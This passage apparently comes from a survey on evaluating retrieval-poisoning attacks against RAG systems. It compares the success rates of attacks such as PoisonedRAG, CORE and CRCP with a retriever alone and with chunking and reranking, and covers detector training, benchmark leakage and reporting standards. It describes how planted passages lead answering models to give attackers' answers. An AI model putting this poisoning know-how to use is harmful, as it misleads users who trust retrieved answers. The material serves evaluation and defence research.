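| CORE, review version | 92.3 | 55.0 | 46.8 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 56.8 | 40.3 |
| Fixed instruction to the model | 59.3 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| Average of three gradient-based attacks | 74.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Both CORE versions and TAP, which use a language model to revise the text over several attempts, stayed fairly effective. The fixed instruction lost two thirds of its success, largely because it diluted the description, which the retriever then often failed to return. The reasoning version of CORE did better in the whole system than with a fixed list, probably because its text repeats the query several times. Yin and colleagues also list the gradient-based attacks among those that mostly fail before reaching the final model. But those attacks almost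 never worked with the fixed list either, so the retrieval stage can't be the main reason they failed.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. Many systems split documents into short chunks before searching them, which can separate the parts of an attack. A reranker may then prefer chunks that answer the question on their own. The researchers compared a system that had only a retriever with one that also split and reranked documents, measuring the percentage of Natural Questions queries for which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer.

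| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| CRCP | 92.8 | 92.2 |

They designed their own attack, CRCP, to survive both steps. Without the part that accounts for the reranker, its success rate fell to 55.8%. The attacker can adapt, so an attack's failure in a full system doesn't mean the system is safe.

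*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports a smaller loss of effectiveness for an attack that edits a real passage on the right subject and adds a fluent false claim. The passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries with an embedding retriever alone, 73.2% after reranking, and 67.3% when the system also used BM25. Adapting the attack to the system with BM25 raised the rate to 71.6%. The rate also fell as the collection grew, from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% with 21 million, probably because more good passages were competing.

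The success rate of a named attack also depends heavily on the test. PoisonedRAG reported 97% success with five planted passages per question, counting any answer that contained the target words. Qian planted one passage, had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, and got 48.2%. The rate also varies with the answering model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the same 15 attack scenarios succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.3 and 14 times against Llama 4.

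Testing a single ranker still helps show what that ranker gets wrong and makes the cause easier to identify. Estimating the risk to users requires testing the whole system, including any damage done by its defences. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same queries with and without the attack, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before, and a single success rate combines these two effects.

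### Real manipulation and ageing test sets

This research seems to lack comparisons with spam from the live web. The closest substitutes are contests in which people edit documents to raise their rank. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), a language model edited one document in a round, and students had written all the others. On a scaled measure of promotion in rank, the model's edits averaged +0.241 and the students' −0.107. The model's versions were also less faithful to the originals (0.623 versus 0.788). Model-written attacks may therefore be stronger than an ordinary website owner's, although students aren't professional spammers.

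*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* uses the harmful documents already in TREC's health collections as another human-written baseline. Their subject matter is realistic, but a page with bad medical advice may not have been written to manipulate a ranker.

Real authors also respond to the results they see. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes how authors in ranking contests copy the current winner, which makes documents more alike over time. A fixed set of attacks doesn't capture this process. *CSP* (2025) simulates it with language models as the authors, because contests between people are hard to run at scale. The simulation can cover many rounds, but it again relies on one writer's habits.

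A published set of attacks can also quickly become easier to detect. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the detector Prompt Guard caught almost none of the CORE attacks. After they trained it on attacks for just 104 queries, its F1 score was about 98% on new queries, in a test where half the descriptions were attacks. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) A developer who trained on the published examples could report similar success without knowing whether the detector would stop a different attack.

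Published attacks could also end up in training data, as other public tests have. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes that researchers now routinely train on datasets from BEIR, a benchmark meant to test retrievers on unfamiliar data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that recent language models, before any fine-tuning, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input.

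Like fresh paraphrases, new attacks generated for each evaluation would give only partial protection. *SHELF* (2026) adds that checks for matching text miss reworded test items in training data. Private data is another safeguard. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) describes RTEB, a benchmark designed to reveal any gap between scores on public and private datasets. A fixed public set still allows systems to be compared on identical text, so a tester could publish one set and keep another private, replacing the private one regularly.

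The labels may change even if the texts don't. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) warns that an LLM judge's decisions can shift when its developer updates the model. A later study may therefore get different labels from a judge with the same name.

### What to disclose

A reader can't judge how widely a result applies without knowing how the researchers made and chose the texts.

| Item | What to report |
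|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model and version, temperature and random seeds |
| Prompts | Full wording and examples, plus any text that a program adds afterwards |
| Rejected items | Their number, the reason for each rejection and, if possible, the texts |
| Selection rule | Attempts per passage and the criterion for keeping one |
| Target ranker | Exact version, and whether its scores guided the writing or selection |
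| Human checks | Sample size, instructions, agreement between people and share of invalid items |
| Unseen rankers | Separate results for rankers that had no part in making or choosing the texts |

If an LLM judge filtered the texts or labelled them, its version and prompt belong in the report too.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend two statistics for planted passages: the share that contain the target question word for word, and the share whose length falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of ordinary passages. Anyone with the texts can calculate both without running a ranker. They also ask for a detector's false-positive rate at the threshold it would use in practice, because without that rate a detector that flags every passage would look perfect. Of the 21 evaluations they examined, 12 had left it out.

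Results should be reported separately for each unseen ranker because an average can hide large differences. Qian built the *SilentRetrieval* passages using the retriever Contriever, and they reached its top ten for 84.6% of queries. On five other retrievers, the rate averaged 64.7% and ranged from 57.2% for a commercial model from Cohere to 72.8% for DPR, whose design is similar to Contriever's.
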